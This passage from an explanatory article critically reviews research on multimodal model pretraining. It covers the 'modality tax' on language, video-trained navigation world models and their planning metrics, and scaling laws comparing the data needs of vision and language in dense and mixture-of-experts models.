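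The effect also depends on the network's design. When text and images shared all their layers, plain colours raised perplexity by 0.272 instead of lowering it by 0.211. When they had separate attention as well as separate feed-forward networks, the benefit shrank to 0.045. These results support the other half of the March diagnosis, that the network's design causes part of the modality tax. Plain colours also helped a model that received raw pixels without a pretrained encoder, so the encoder's earlier training with language cannot explain the benefit.

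The follow-up's evidence on captions is mixed. In one experiment, the researchers started with 50 billion tokens of text and added up to 200 billion tokens of image-captioning data. Language scores fell slightly, which the researchers again attributed to the wording of the captions. Adding image-generation data, with or without captioning data, caused only small fluctuations.

Longer runs of a trillion tokens showed no such harm. The researchers kept text at half the mixture and raised the share of image-captioning training from 5 to 45 percent, reducing image-generation training by the same amount. Perplexity stayed between 15.98 and 16.06, with no trend. Both kinds of training included captions, so this does not show what would happen without them, but it suggests that learning to write captions harms language no more than learning to generate images from them. The share of ordinary text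 mattered far more. Cutting it from 50 to 10 percent raised perplexity from 15.98 to 19.27.

The researchers also studied which kinds of knowledge carry over between describing and drawing. They generated about a million scenes of simple objects, such as cubes and spheres, and removed one concept from one type of training. A model might be trained to answer questions about yellow objects but never to draw them. Knowledge of colours and shapes did not carry over in either direction. Knowledge of spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects partly carried over from describing to drawing. From drawing to describing, only knowledge of number carried over, and only slightly. The researchers tested each concept on 100 items, so chance could shift a score by up to about 10 percentage points.

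Practice at drawing did make later learning easier. When the researchers then taught the models about a missing colour or shape, those that had already drawn it learned to answer questions about it faster. During this retraining, they averaged 13 to 27 percentage points higher accuracy than models that had never encountered the concept. Uncaptioned video trains a model only to predict frames, which is a form of drawing. If the same pattern holds for video, a model may learn things from it that it cannot express in words until it has trained on some questions. But the researchers worked mostly with still images, and they list video among the open problems.

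The order of training also mattered. When a model trained longer on text alone before receiving images, its language scores improved a little and then levelled off, while most of its visual scores fell steadily. This supports training on everything from the beginning, as Tong and colleagues did. It also means their results may not apply to the common practice of adding images to a finished language model.

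The researchers tested their preferred mixture in models with 13.5 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. A mixture of 70 percent text, 25 percent practice at describing and 5 percent practice at drawing did better than one with 50, 25 and 25 percent. It averaged 43.1 percent on VQA, compared with 41.4, and scored 0.482 on GenEval, compared with 0.467, even though it included only a fifth as much practice at drawing. The researchers trained none of these large models on text alone, so these runs cannot show whether the modality tax shrinks or grows with scale.

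### Tests by an independent group

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, tested part of the March result with their own models and data in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. They trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. Average scores on 16 language tests stayed about the same however much image data they added.

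Adding image data still increased the computation needed to predict text as well as a text-only model. Wu and colleagues estimated that a model whose image data equalled 10 percent of its text needed 4.7 percent more computation in total, and one at 30 percent needed 16.9 percent more. These increases were smaller than the added shares of image data, so the mixed models needed slightly less ordinary text to reach the same level. But the image data took more computation than the text it replaced.

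The same group then ran a control missing from the March study. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on identical text, including captions, but replaced every image in one model's data with blank padding of the same length. If images harmed language, the model trained on real images should have been worse at predicting ordinary text. Across the pairs, the difference between the two models ranged from −0.095 to +0.128 percent and averaged almost zero.

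This is good evidence that images do not harm language when a model only takes them as input. It does not show whether captions cause harm, because both models trained on the same captions. The models also never predicted images, so the experiment could not detect the competition that the August follow-up found between predicting text and predicting realistic pictures. Neither of the group's studies used video, so only Meta's own experiments support the finding that uncaptioned video does little harm to language.

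Wu and colleagues found that training on images helped their models with some tasks that involved no pictures. On 15 text-only tests of spatial reasoning, the largest model scored 44.3 percent when trained with real images and 39.9 percent when trained with blank ones. The advantage appeared at five of the six model sizes but did not grow steadily with size. During the largest model's training, the advantage was most consistent on tasks such as tracking where objects are, following a route and planning how to stack blocks. On questions about physical common sense, it averaged close to zero over the course of training.

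## Navigation tests: predicting the view after a move

Training on uncaptioned video barely changed how well the models predicted text. It made the largest difference in predicting what a robot's camera will show after the robot moves, a task with hardly any words. Press reports that AI learns how the world works from video are based mainly on two experiments with this task.

### The recordings and the task

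In *Navigation World Models* (2024), Bar, Zhou and colleagues built the task from four collections of robot recordings. The largest, HuRoN, has more than 75 hours from a robot vacuum cleaner moving among people indoors. RECON has 40 hours from a small wheeled robot in nine outdoor environments. SCAND adds 8.7 hours from a wheeled robot and a robot dog at the University of Texas, and TartanDrive adds 5 hours from an off-road vehicle.

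Each recording includes the robot's position and heading, so the researchers could calculate the movement between any two frames. They divided distances by the robot's average step to put the movements of a slow vacuum cleaner and a fast off-road vehicle on the same scale. Each training example consists of four frames, a movement, and the frame the camera recorded after the movement.

Bar and colleagues gave their model a dedicated component to process the three numbers that describe a movement (forward, sideways and turn), whereas Tong and colleagues wrote the numbers as text.

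To do well at this task, a model has to use the movement command, not just continue the video plausibly. Bar and colleagues measured prediction error with LPIPS, which runs two images through an older image-recognition network and compares the network's internal activity. Identical images score 0. When they gave their model both the movement and the time that would pass, its prediction of the view four seconds ahead had an LPIPS of 0.295. With only the time, the error rose to 0.760.

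### One planning trial

Tong and colleagues used the model to plan short routes, with a search procedure from the earlier project. They scored these routes rather than the predicted frames.

A trial starts with four frames from a recording and a goal image, which shows what the camera recorded up to two seconds later. Suppose the goal image shows a gate that looks larger, and further to the left, than it does now. Going forward and turning slightly right would produce such a view. The procedure has to discover this by trying out movements in the model's predictions:

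1. The software draws 120 candidate plans at random from a bell-shaped distribution. In the original version of the procedure, each plan is a straight line defined by a forward distance, a sideways distance and a turn at the end.
2. It divides each plan into eight steps of a quarter of a second.
3. The model generates the view after the first step, uses that view as context for the second, and continues until it has generated all eight.
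4. The software calculates the LPIPS between the eighth view and the goal image.
5. It keeps the five plans with the lowest LPIPS and averages their movements into a final plan.

One trial requires 960 generated frames. Each frame takes 25 denoising steps, so the network makes 24,000 passes per trial. The researchers ran each trial three times.

A good plan is partly due to the search. Bar and colleagues set the centre and spread of the forward distances separately for each collection, so the candidates already suited the way that collection's robot tended to move. A fairly weak model can therefore produce a reasonable plan, though this does not bias comparisons between models that use the same search.

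Tong and colleagues call the planning "zero-shot" because the model was never trained to choose a route. However, they tested it on RECON, which Bar and colleagues class as a known environment because the training and test recordings come from the same nine locations.

### Two measures of error

The researchers compared each plan with the path that the robot had actually taken. Absolute trajectory error (ATE) measures how far apart the two paths are at matching moments. Relative pose error (RPE) compares the individual moves, so a single wrong move doesn't count again at every later step. In a simple form that leaves out turns, with planned positions pᵢ and recorded positions qᵢ,

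ATE = (1/n) × Σ ‖pᵢ − qᵢ‖

RPE = (1/n) × Σ ‖(pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁) − (qᵢ − qᵢ₋₁)‖.

For example, suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and swerves around a bush during its second step, while the plan goes straight ahead:

| Step | Recorded position | Planned position | Distance between them | Error in this move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | 1 | 0 |
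| 4 | (4, 1) | (4, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The ATE is 3/4 = 0.75 and the RPE is 1/4 = 0.25. (Many programs square the errors before averaging and then take the square root, which would give 0.87 and 0.5.)

A planner that proposes only straight lines cannot reduce the error to zero here, however good the model's predictions are. The line that ends exactly at the goal passes through (1, 0.25), (2, 0.5) and (3, 0.75), and its ATE is 0.25.

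Robots mostly drive forward, so a test made of typical recordings would reward a planner that always said "forward". Bar and colleagues therefore ranked the possible test cases by how badly that rule predicted them and kept the 100 worst for each collection. Even on these cases, their model did not always beat the rule by much:

| Collection | ATE, always going forward | ATE, planning with the Navigation World Model |
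|---|---|---|
| RECON | 1.92 | 1.13 |
| SCAND | 2.97 | 1.28 |
| TartanDrive | 5.75 | 5.63 |
| HuRoN | 4.14 | 4.12 |

On HuRoN, the gap is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the planner. Tong and colleagues describe navigation results only for RECON, one of the two collections where planning clearly worked. That makes sense for comparing training mixtures, since a test on which every model does about as well as "forward" could not separate them. But results from RECON alone don't show whether video also helps with the other robots and settings.

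### Adding video to the navigation data

Tong and colleagues first trained a model on 50 billion tokens of navigation data alone. They then tried five ways of adding another 50 billion tokens: more navigation data, web text, image-text pairs, video with written descriptions of actions, and uncaptioned video.

Doubling the navigation data moderately improved both ATE and RPE. Adding uncaptioned video improved them most, and the other three additions also helped. The models trained on 100 billion tokens all had the same training budget, so extra computation cannot explain why video helped more than additional navigation data.

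This is the most direct evidence for the headlines, but Tong and colleagues show the size of the gain only in a chart and give no figures in the text. They also don't mention repeating any training runs. Running each planning trial three times averages out luck in the search, but two models trained on the same mixture with different random starting values would also score somewhat differently. Without a second training run, nobody can tell whether the smaller differences, such as those between kinds of added data, would appear again.

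The small supply of navigation recordings also weakens the comparison. The four collections total about 129 hours, and Bar and colleagues used about 80 percent of the segments for training. At four frames a second and 258 tokens a frame, that is about 1.5 million frames, or 380 million tokens. If Tong and colleagues used all four collections in this way, each frame would appear about 130 times in 50 billion tokens and about 260 times in 100 billion. The added video, at one frame a second, could have contained six years of footage without repeating a clip.

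Training on the same four frames again can still provide a new example, because those frames can be paired with many different target views, each with its own movement. Bar and colleagues drew targets from up to 16 seconds before or after the starting point. The places, lighting and obstacles stay the same, however. The experiment shows that new general video helps more than another hundred or so passes through the same robot recordings, but not whether it helps more than an equal amount of new robot recordings, which a company deciding whether to send out more robots would want to know.

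### Why video might help

A moving camera reveals how far away things are. Suppose a bush is 2 metres ahead of a robot and 1 metre to its left, and the corner of a building is 20 metres ahead and 10 metres to the left. A simple camera places an object in the picture according to

sideways position = f × (distance to the side) / (distance ahead),

where f depends on the lens. Both objects start at 0.5f, so they line up. After the robot rolls forward 1 metre, the bush is at 1/1 = 1.0f, which is the very edge of the picture for a lens with a 90-degree view. The corner of the building has moved only to 10/19, or about 0.53f. If the robot turns on the spot instead, the two stay lined up.

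The model needs some sense of depth to generate the correct view, and a single picture shows depth only indirectly. Any video from a moving camera contains many examples of near objects moving across the frame faster than distant ones. The model could learn this pattern from uncaptioned video, and would then need the navigation data only to link the pattern to the numbers in a command.

Video training may have helped partly because predicting frames is practice at generating images, and clearer images give the planner a better basis for comparing the last view with the goal. Training on captioned photographs also helped, although they contain no movement, which suggests that general practice with images accounts for part of the gain. Video did better than the photographs, which points to some benefit from movement, but the two sources also differ in subject matter and in whether they come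 with text. Training on the same video with its frames in random order would have been a good control, because if that helped as much as ordinary video, the model could not have been learning from motion.

The gain from plain text needs another explanation, which may be that web text gives the model experience with numbers. This model receives movements as strings of digits, and a network trained only on navigation data has to learn from that data that +4.96 is close to +5.01 and far from −4.96. The older model's dedicated component would not have had this problem, so some of the benefit of text may be specific to models that receive commands as text.

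Training on uncaptioned video produced a larger gain than training on video with written descriptions of actions, which seems surprising because the described video more closely resembles the navigation task. The difference may come from the formats. A described clip has one to four frames before the description and one to four after it, while an uncaptioned sequence can run to 15 frames, which gives the model more context for each prediction. Either way, the largest gain did not depend on descriptions written by another AI model.

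### Earlier and later results with unlabelled video

Bar and colleagues had already tried adding video without recorded movements, and it mostly made predictions worse. They used 908 hours from Ego4D, a collection filmed by people wearing cameras, and chose activities such as walking, cycling and grocery shopping. For predictions four seconds ahead, LPIPS (lower is better) rose from 0.295 to 0.368 on RECON, from 0.250 to 0.377 on HuRoN, and slightly on TartanDrive. It fell slightly on SCAND, where people walk through the scene, and from 0.658 to 0.652 on recordings from Stanford buildings that the model had never trained on.

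These results do not directly contradict the 2026 experiment. Bar and colleagues measured the quality of predicted images, while Tong and colleagues measured the routes a planner chose using such images. The new experiment kept the amount of navigation data constant when it added video, used perhaps 60 times as much video, and had a different network and visual encoder. Any of these differences could have turned a loss into a gain. But the older result shows that adding general video does not always help a model in places it already knows, even when people filmed the video while moving around.

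*OpenNWM* (2026), published in November, further supports using unlabelled video. Its training set has 17.5 million frames of navigation video from 15 sources, without recorded movements. The model uses this video to learn "latent actions", internal codes that stand for the movement between one view and the next. Training on recordings with known movements then connects the codes to real distances and turns. This improved navigation, as well as predictions in familiar and new settings.

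The video used in *OpenNWM* all came from navigation, and the method was designed to recover movement from it. Tong and colleagues used a much broader mixture, including clips of hands moving household objects, and simply trained the model to predict the next frame. *OpenNWM* therefore supports the idea that video without commands can improve a navigation model, but not the stronger idea that almost any video can.

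### The 1 percent result

The other experiment tested how much navigation data a model needs once it has plenty of general data. Tong and colleagues varied navigation data from 0.1 to 25 percent of a 200-billion-token total and filled the rest with image-text pairs and clips that had written descriptions of actions.

| Navigation share | Navigation data | Image-text pairs and described clips | Text | Uncaptioned video |
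|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 billion | 99.8 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| 1% | 2 billion | 98 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| 25% | 50 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion |

Performance became competitive at 1 percent, and larger shares barely improved it. Tong and colleagues conclude that the model gets most of the ability from general pretraining. In their lay summary, they suggest that better world models may not need "large-scale collection of domain-specific data".

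One percent is 2 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million worked examples, at five frames each, of the exact task the researchers tested. By the estimate above, that is also enough to show the model every frame of the available recordings about five times. At 0.1 percent, the model would see roughly half of the frames once.

The results may therefore have levelled off because the model was getting very little new navigation data beyond 1 percent. Language models similarly gain less and less from later passes over the same text. To find out whether developers can do without large collections of robot recordings, the researchers would have needed to train on different amounts of recordings, such as 1, 10 and 100 hours. As described, the study varied only the share of navigation data in the training mixture.

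The flat curve may also reflect a trade-off. As navigation data rose from 1 to 25 percent, image-text pairs and described clips, both of which had improved navigation in the earlier experiment, fell from 98 billion to 50 billion tokens. Losing that data could have cancelled some of the benefit of adding navigation data.

ThePrint's reading, that the other 99 percent of the ability came from ordinary video, assumes that the navigation data contributed almost nothing, and the experiment cannot show that. Consider two imaginary sets of results, both measured by ATE:

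| Training data | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion navigation tokens only | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 billion navigation tokens plus 198 billion general tokens | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50 billion navigation tokens plus 150 billion general tokens | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In case A, nearly all of the model's ability comes from the navigation data. In case B, the model needs general training to do much better than a rule of always going forward. Yet the score levels off at 1 percent in both cases. The first row would distinguish them, but Tong and colleagues don't describe a model trained on 2 billion navigation tokens alone. They also don't describe one trained on general data alone, which would have shown how much ability "emerges" without practice at the task.

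The earlier experiment is some evidence that case A is too extreme, since adding general video to 50 billion navigation tokens still improved the score. But every model in that experiment had at least 50 billion tokens of navigation data. Together, the two experiments support the claims that general data helps and that training with a small share of navigation data gives about the same score as training with a large one. They do not prove Tong and colleagues' claim that the ability comes "primarily" from general data.

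### Steering with keys and sentences

The paper also contains sequences of generated views that show the model following commands. Some of the commands are the keys W, A, S and D, which many computer games use for movement. The researchers translated each key into the numbers that the model had learned from the robot recordings:

| Key | Forward | Sideways | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
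| S | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A | +0.2 | 0 | +0.5 (left) |
| D | +0.2 | 0 | −0.5 (right) |

According to The Decoder's caption for one of these illustrations, the model responds to keys and sentences "without ever seeing such input during training". That is misleading for the keys, because when a person presses W, the model receives a movement in its usual format. The least familiar command may be S, because Bar and colleagues had removed backward driving from the recordings. Even that may not have been new, since their own model was also trained to predict earlier frames, and returning to an earlier view looks much like reversing.

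The model also accepts commands written as sentences. In one illustration, it receives four frames of an outdoor scene with buildings and the command "get out of the shadow!", and generates views in which the camera does so. Other commands include "go on the road" and "take big steps forward". None of the robot recordings came with commands like these. To follow them deliberately, the model has to connect a word such as "shadow" with part of the picture and then generate a movement relative to it, which a system that accepts only distances and turns cannot do.

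Tong and colleagues call this ability "zero-shot", meaning that the model did not train on the task. That is true only in the narrow sense that the model had not trained on using sentences to steer a robot's camera. Their training data included the 12 million YouTube clips with written descriptions of actions. They had told the AI model that wrote the descriptions to concentrate on physical actions and not just changes in appearance. If the model in the illustrations trained on these clips, as the models in the 1 percent experiment did, it had a lot of practice at turning a sentence about an action into the frames that follow.

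The illustrations are also selected examples, with no success rate. A model that always moved the camera forward, whatever the command, would satisfy "take big steps forward" and would often leave a shadow or reach a road as well. This is a likely failure because most movement in the recordings is forward. The paper's examples of different commands applied to the same starting frames make it less likely that the commands have no effect. A proper test would use a few hundred commands, many of them incompatible with going forward, and ask people who had not seen the command to say where the camera went.

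### How little physics the task requires

The planning test covers at most two seconds of movement through mostly still scenes. Predicting how the view changes in that time requires some understanding of depth and layout, which counts as knowledge of the physical world, but hardly any understanding of mechanics.

The way the data describes movement removes much of the physical prediction that the test might otherwise require. Bar and colleagues note that in a simulator, a command to drive forward can leave the robot where it was if a wall blocks it. For the real recordings, they calculated each "action" afterwards from the robot's change of position, so a robot that pushed against a wall without moving would appear in the data with a movement of zero. Because the model receives the distance the robot actually covered, it never has to predict whether a wall will stop the robot, whether the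 wheels will slip, or how hard the robot must push to shift a box.

Navigation models are known to struggle with objects that move by themselves. Bar and colleagues report that their model had trouble simulating the motion of pedestrians. Tong and colleagues ran their test on RECON, which consists mainly of outdoor scenes without the close contact with people that HuRoN records. A model could therefore do well on RECON even if it treated everything around it as stationary.

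The task is also a weak test of whether a model keeps track of objects that are out of view. When the robot turns, part of the new view was outside the earlier frames, so the model has to fill it in using what it learned from similar places, or from the same place. The robot may also move past a bush until it is out of view and then turn back towards it. A model that had lost track of the bush would get the last view wrong. But Tong and colleagues report no separate score for such cases, so a good average does not show that the model keeps track of what has gone out of view.

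## Scaling experiments: how much visual data larger models need

In the navigation experiments, the researchers varied the training data but not the size of the model. Developers who hope video can make up for a shortage of text also need to know how much visual data a larger model can use. Tong and colleagues measured this separately for text and images, and concluded that vision is "significantly more data-hungry than language". They estimated that the difference grows with model size.

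### Finding the best size for a budget

Training a dense model, which uses the same parameters for every token, takes roughly

C = 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when training corrects it. With a fixed budget, a larger model must therefore train on fewer tokens. A budget of 10²¹ operations would pay for any of these:

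| Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 167 billion |
| 3 billion | 56 billion |
| 10 billion | 17 billion |

Tong and colleagues trained models of several sizes with the same compute budget to find the best size for that budget. A model that is too small lacks the capacity to learn from all its data, while one that is too large uses up the budget before it has learned much. The researchers measured each model's loss on held-out data, fitted a parabola to the losses against the logarithm of model size, and took its lowest point as the best size. DeepMind used the same method in 2022 to plan its language model Chinchilla.

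The researchers then repeated the procedure with other budgets and fitted power laws to the results:

best N ∝ Cᵃ and best D ∝ Cᵇ, with a + b = 1.

The exponents add up to 1 because N times D has to grow in step with C. For dense models, they were as follows:

| | a (model size) | b (data) | With ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.47 | 0.53 | model 3.0 times larger, 3.4 times the data |
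| Vision | 0.37 | 0.63 | model 2.3 times larger, 4.3 times the data |

The results for language were close to Chinchilla's, in which model size and the amount of data grow at nearly the same rate. For vision, more of any extra computation should go into data.

### Where the 14-fold and 51-fold figures come from

Since N grows as Cᵃ, C grows as N^(1/a), and the best amount of data grows as N^(b/a). For language, b/a is 0.53/0.47, or about 1.13. For vision it is 0.63/0.37, or about 1.70. The need for visual data relative to text therefore grows as

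N^(1.70 − 1.13) = N^0.57.

Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies the ratio by 100^0.57, or about 14. Going from 1 billion to 1 trillion multiplies it by 1,000^0.57, or about 51.

The two figures measure growth in the ratio, so the ratio itself also depends on its starting value. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters needed 20 billion tokens of each kind, which matches a common rule of thumb for text. A model with 1 trillion parameters would then need about 49 trillion text tokens and 2,500 trillion visual tokens. The visual tokens would amount to about 310,000 years of video at one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame.

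Tong and colleagues describe a dilemma in which developers must either give vision too little data or use too much computation on language. This assumes a fixed ratio of text to images. Developers could instead raise the share of images as models grow, but computation would soon limit them. Training a trillion-parameter dense model on 2,500 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 1,500 times the pretraining computation that Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, estimate for Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model.

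These projections extend far beyond the experiments. The largest budget for which Tong and colleagues report results is 10²¹ operations, which is enough to train a dense model of about 3 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. A trillion-parameter model would be more than 300 times that size. Over that range, small errors in the exponents change the projections substantially. If the data exponent for vision were 0.60 instead of 0.63, the 51-fold increase would shrink to 13-fold.

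Predictions of a larger model's performance can be inaccurate even over a short extrapolation. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained video models with up to 1.1 billion parameters on recordings from cars, then predicted the loss of a model eight times larger. They predicted a loss of 0.0753 and measured 0.0781, an error of 3.6 percent. Since the 1.1-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.0828, the larger model achieved less than two-thirds of the expected improvement. Besnier and colleagues think this was probably because they had to lower the learning rate to keep the larger model's training stable.

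### What the visual score measured

The vision exponents come from the flow-matching loss on CC12M, a collection of captioned photographs. They show how much data a model needs to get better at removing noise from still images. Tong and colleagues did not derive exponents for predicting video frames, planning a robot's route or answering questions about images, and those exponents could be quite different.

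Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, found that estimates of how much data a model needs can depend heavily on how it is scored. They trained models to predict small images one pixel at a time. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the best amount of data grew three to five times faster when they scored the models on completing half-hidden pictures than on recognising objects. Judged by prediction loss, the models needed more than 400 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for text, which supports the idea that vision needs a lot of data. But at higher image resolutions, the best strategy shifted towards larger models.

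A lower denoising loss may not even mean that a model predicts events more accurately. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained video models from scratch to show what happens to a small Rubik's Cube over nine given turns. The camera shows only three faces, so the model has to track stickers that turn out of view and come back. After 1.5 million training videos, a model with 1 billion parameters had a lower loss than one with 70 million. Yet it got all the visible stickers right in only 3.7 percent of the frames that followed a turn, compared with 41 percent for the smaller model.

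With more training, the large model reached 83.7 percent. Within each model, accuracy generally improved as the loss fell. Researchers can therefore use the loss to track a given model's progress, but it is a poor guide to which of two model sizes better predicts what will happen. Scaling laws depend on comparing sizes, so the budget that gives the clearest pictures may not give the best understanding of movement.

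### Sending each token to a few experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the separate feed-forward networks for text and vision with many smaller ones in each layer, called experts, and a router that learns which of them to use. For each token, the router scores all the experts and picks a fixed number with the highest scores. In the researchers' main design, it picks 16 out of 256. Because the model uses only the chosen experts, it can have far more parameters without needing more computation per token.

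Tong and colleagues first tested how finely to divide the model's experts, keeping the total at 13.5 billion parameters, with 1.5 billion active for each token. Replacing 16 large experts, one of them active, with 256 small ones, 16 of them active, substantially improved results for both text and images. Image results improved little beyond 64 experts, but text results kept improving up to 256.

The researchers then kept 16 small experts active and raised the total number from 32 to 1,008. This increased the model from 2.3 billion to 51.5 billion parameters, while the number of active parameters stayed at about 1.5 billion. Each model trained on 57 billion tokens, half web text and half Shutterstock images. Perplexity, denoising loss and the GenEval image score all improved as the number of experts grew. When they replaced SigLIP 2 with the FLUX.1 encoder, text continued to improve but the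 denoising loss levelled off.

In a separate comparison, an MoE model lowered perplexity to 12.49, from 15.06 for a dense model trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. No change of training data improved perplexity nearly as much. The MoE model also raised the DPG-Bench image score from 0.57 to 0.63. The dense model already had separate feed-forward networks for text and vision, and the MoE model also beat a design that adds separate attention for each. However, the MoE model had 13.5 billion parameters in total, according to The Decoder, while the study's default dense model has 2.3 billion. All 13.5 billion have to fit in memory, including the idle ones. Tong and colleagues add that tokens spread unevenly across the experts, which makes it hard to use the hardware fully.

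### Text experts, vision experts and mixed ones

The researchers counted how often the router in an MoE model trained on 1 trillion tokens sent text and image tokens to each expert. They called an expert a text expert if its selection rate for text was more than three times its rate for images, a vision expert if the reverse was true, and multimodal otherwise.

Most experts specialised in text, although training penalised uneven use of experts. Text experts dominated the early layers, while vision and multimodal experts became more common in later ones. The same vision experts handled captioning and image generation, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the two tasks in every layer. They also worked at all noise levels, with little sign that some concentrated on rough outlines and others on detail.

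Tong and colleagues connect the large number of text experts to their scaling laws, in which language benefits more from extra parameters and vision from extra data. Another possible explanation is that the visual encoder gives this model a head start, so vision may need fewer experts than it would in a model that started from pixels.

Other researchers disagree about how common such specialisation is. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, also found that experts specialise in text or images, mainly in the first and last layers. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, found no such division. In their models, the router chose two of only 16 experts for each token, so each expert may have had to handle a wider range of material.

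### Why the gap narrows

Tong and colleagues repeated the scaling experiments with MoE models that used one-sixteenth of their experts for each token. The data exponent rose from 0.53 to 0.59 for language and from 0.63 to 0.64 for vision, so the gap between them shrank from 0.10 to 0.05.

In these calculations, N includes only active parameters. According to the researchers, idle experts supply the capacity needed for language, so the active part of the network can grow more slowly, leaving more of the compute budget for data. The best split for vision already leaned towards data, so its exponent hardly changed.

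For MoE models, the same derivation gives lower figures than the headline ones. The ratio of visual data to text grows as N^0.34, or about 5-fold at 100 billion active parameters and 10-fold at 1 trillion. The gap narrows because language needs more data, while vision needs no less. With ten times the computation, the best amount of text grows 3.9-fold in an MoE model, compared with 3.4-fold in a dense one. The narrower gap therefore has a drawback for developers who are turning to video because text is running out.

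### Joint and separate training at equal computation

The researchers also compared models trained on both text and images with models trained on only one of them. At 10²¹ operations, the results were as follows (lower is better for both measures):

| | Perplexity, joint | Perplexity, text only | Image FID, joint | Image FID, images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 13.3 | 13.6 | 39.3 | 41.5 |
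| MoE | 12.3 | 12.0 | 39.2 | 39.8 |

Joint training slightly improved text prediction in the dense model, slightly worsened it in the MoE model, and improved image scores in both. The differences in text perplexity correspond to about 1 percent of the loss. When Khandelwal and colleagues trained models three times with different random seeds, the loss varied by less than 0.3 percent. If Tong and colleagues' models are similarly stable, both differences are real but small.

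Tong and colleagues do not say what counts towards the 10²¹ operations, and this affects how impressive the dense result is. If the total covers all of the joint model's training, the model beat a text-only model while using part of its computation on images. If it covers only the computation used on text, the result mainly repeats the earlier finding that adding visual data to the same amount of text does little harm.

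Studies that measure the two effects separately make the more impressive interpretation less likely. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, mixed models needed more total computation to match a text-only one. Khandelwal and colleagues, including Luke Zettlemoyer, a senior author of the March study, found that text and images interfere with each other even in MoE models. They estimate that in a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion visual tokens, the visual tokens cancel the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. They also found that text helps a model describe images but makes it worse at generating them, whereas text helped with generation in the March study.

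Images may become more useful as models grow, at least for understanding text that comes with them. When Wu and colleagues replaced the images with blank padding, loss on the accompanying text rose by 3.4 percent at the smallest budget and 8.1 percent at the largest. On ordinary text, the best balance between model size and data was almost the same with or without real images.

### Whether other studies find the same asymmetry

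Shukor and colleagues calculated scaling laws for joint models of vision and language in 2025, using 457 models, although these produced only text. The Decoder nevertheless reported that Tong and colleagues were the first to do so. Several groups have since published their own exponents. A higher exponent in this table means the best amount of data grows faster with computation.

| Study | Network | What the visual score measures | Data exponent, text | Data exponent, visual data |
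|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Dense | Removing noise from images | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues | MoE | Removing noise from images | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Shukor and colleagues | Dense | Predicting captions | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Wu and colleagues | MoE | Predicting text that accompanies images | 0.35 | 0.31–0.38 |
| Chen and colleagues, with encoder | MoE | Predicting text that accompanies images | 0.58 | 0.54 |
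| Chen and colleagues, no encoder | MoE | Predicting text that accompanies images | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | MoE | Predicting image tokens and captions | 0.50 | 0.50 |

None of the other groups found that the need for visual data grows clearly faster than the need for text. Chen and colleagues found the opposite. The exponents for text alone range from 0.35 to 0.59, a much wider spread than the 0.10 gap that Tong and colleagues found between vision and language. Details such as the choice of data and the method of counting parameters evidently affect these numbers strongly, so only comparisons within a study are very informative.

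Three of the groups scored their models only on text, so their results do not directly contradict the March study, since a model can learn to describe a photograph without learning to produce one. Khandelwal and colleagues provide a closer test because their models also generate images. They found from 268 training runs that model size and data should grow equally fast for both text and images. But their models build an image from a fixed vocabulary of visual tokens instead of removing noise, and they warn that a different tokenizer or loss could change the exponents.

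Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the visual encoder also affects scaling. When they removed a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder and fed image patches directly into the main network, the exponent for model size rose from 0.46 to 0.57. Without the encoder, the network had to learn to process images itself and needed more parameters to do so. The main network in the March study may therefore seem to need a lot of data but relatively few parameters partly because SigLIP 2 supplies visual knowledge that the network would otherwise need parameters to learn.

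Besnier and colleagues ran the experiments most relevant to video, since they trained with flow matching on moving scenes. Longer training reduced the loss much faster than a larger model did, with exponents of about 0.74 and 0.21. This means that extra computation should go mostly into model size, because the part of the loss due to too little training soon becomes small, and what remains is due to the model's size. In the standard formula, these two rates imply that the best model size grows as C^0.78 and the amount of training only as C^0.22. Besnier and colleagues did not calculate those exponents themselves, but they too found that larger budgets favour larger models. Driving video is much less varied than the photographs in CC12M, which may be one reason the results differ so much.

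More training also doesn't always require new recordings. When Besnier and colleagues cut their collection from 5,500 hours to 55 and repeated it nearly 200 times, the loss rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. They suggest that repetition does little harm because flow matching adds fresh noise on every pass, so a repeated clip still gives the model a new exercise. But Khandelwal and colleagues, whose models predict fixed image tokens, found that a third pass over the same images was worth only 23 percent as much as new images.

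If flow matching tolerates repetition this well, the robot recordings in the navigation experiments may have stayed useful for many more passes than they would have in a language model. That would make it more impressive that general video helped more than extra passes did. However, Besnier and colleagues tested a model with 135 million parameters, less than a tenth of the number Tong and colleagues' default model uses for each token, and a larger model may stop benefiting from a small collection after fewer passes.

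## Tests with possible and impossible videos

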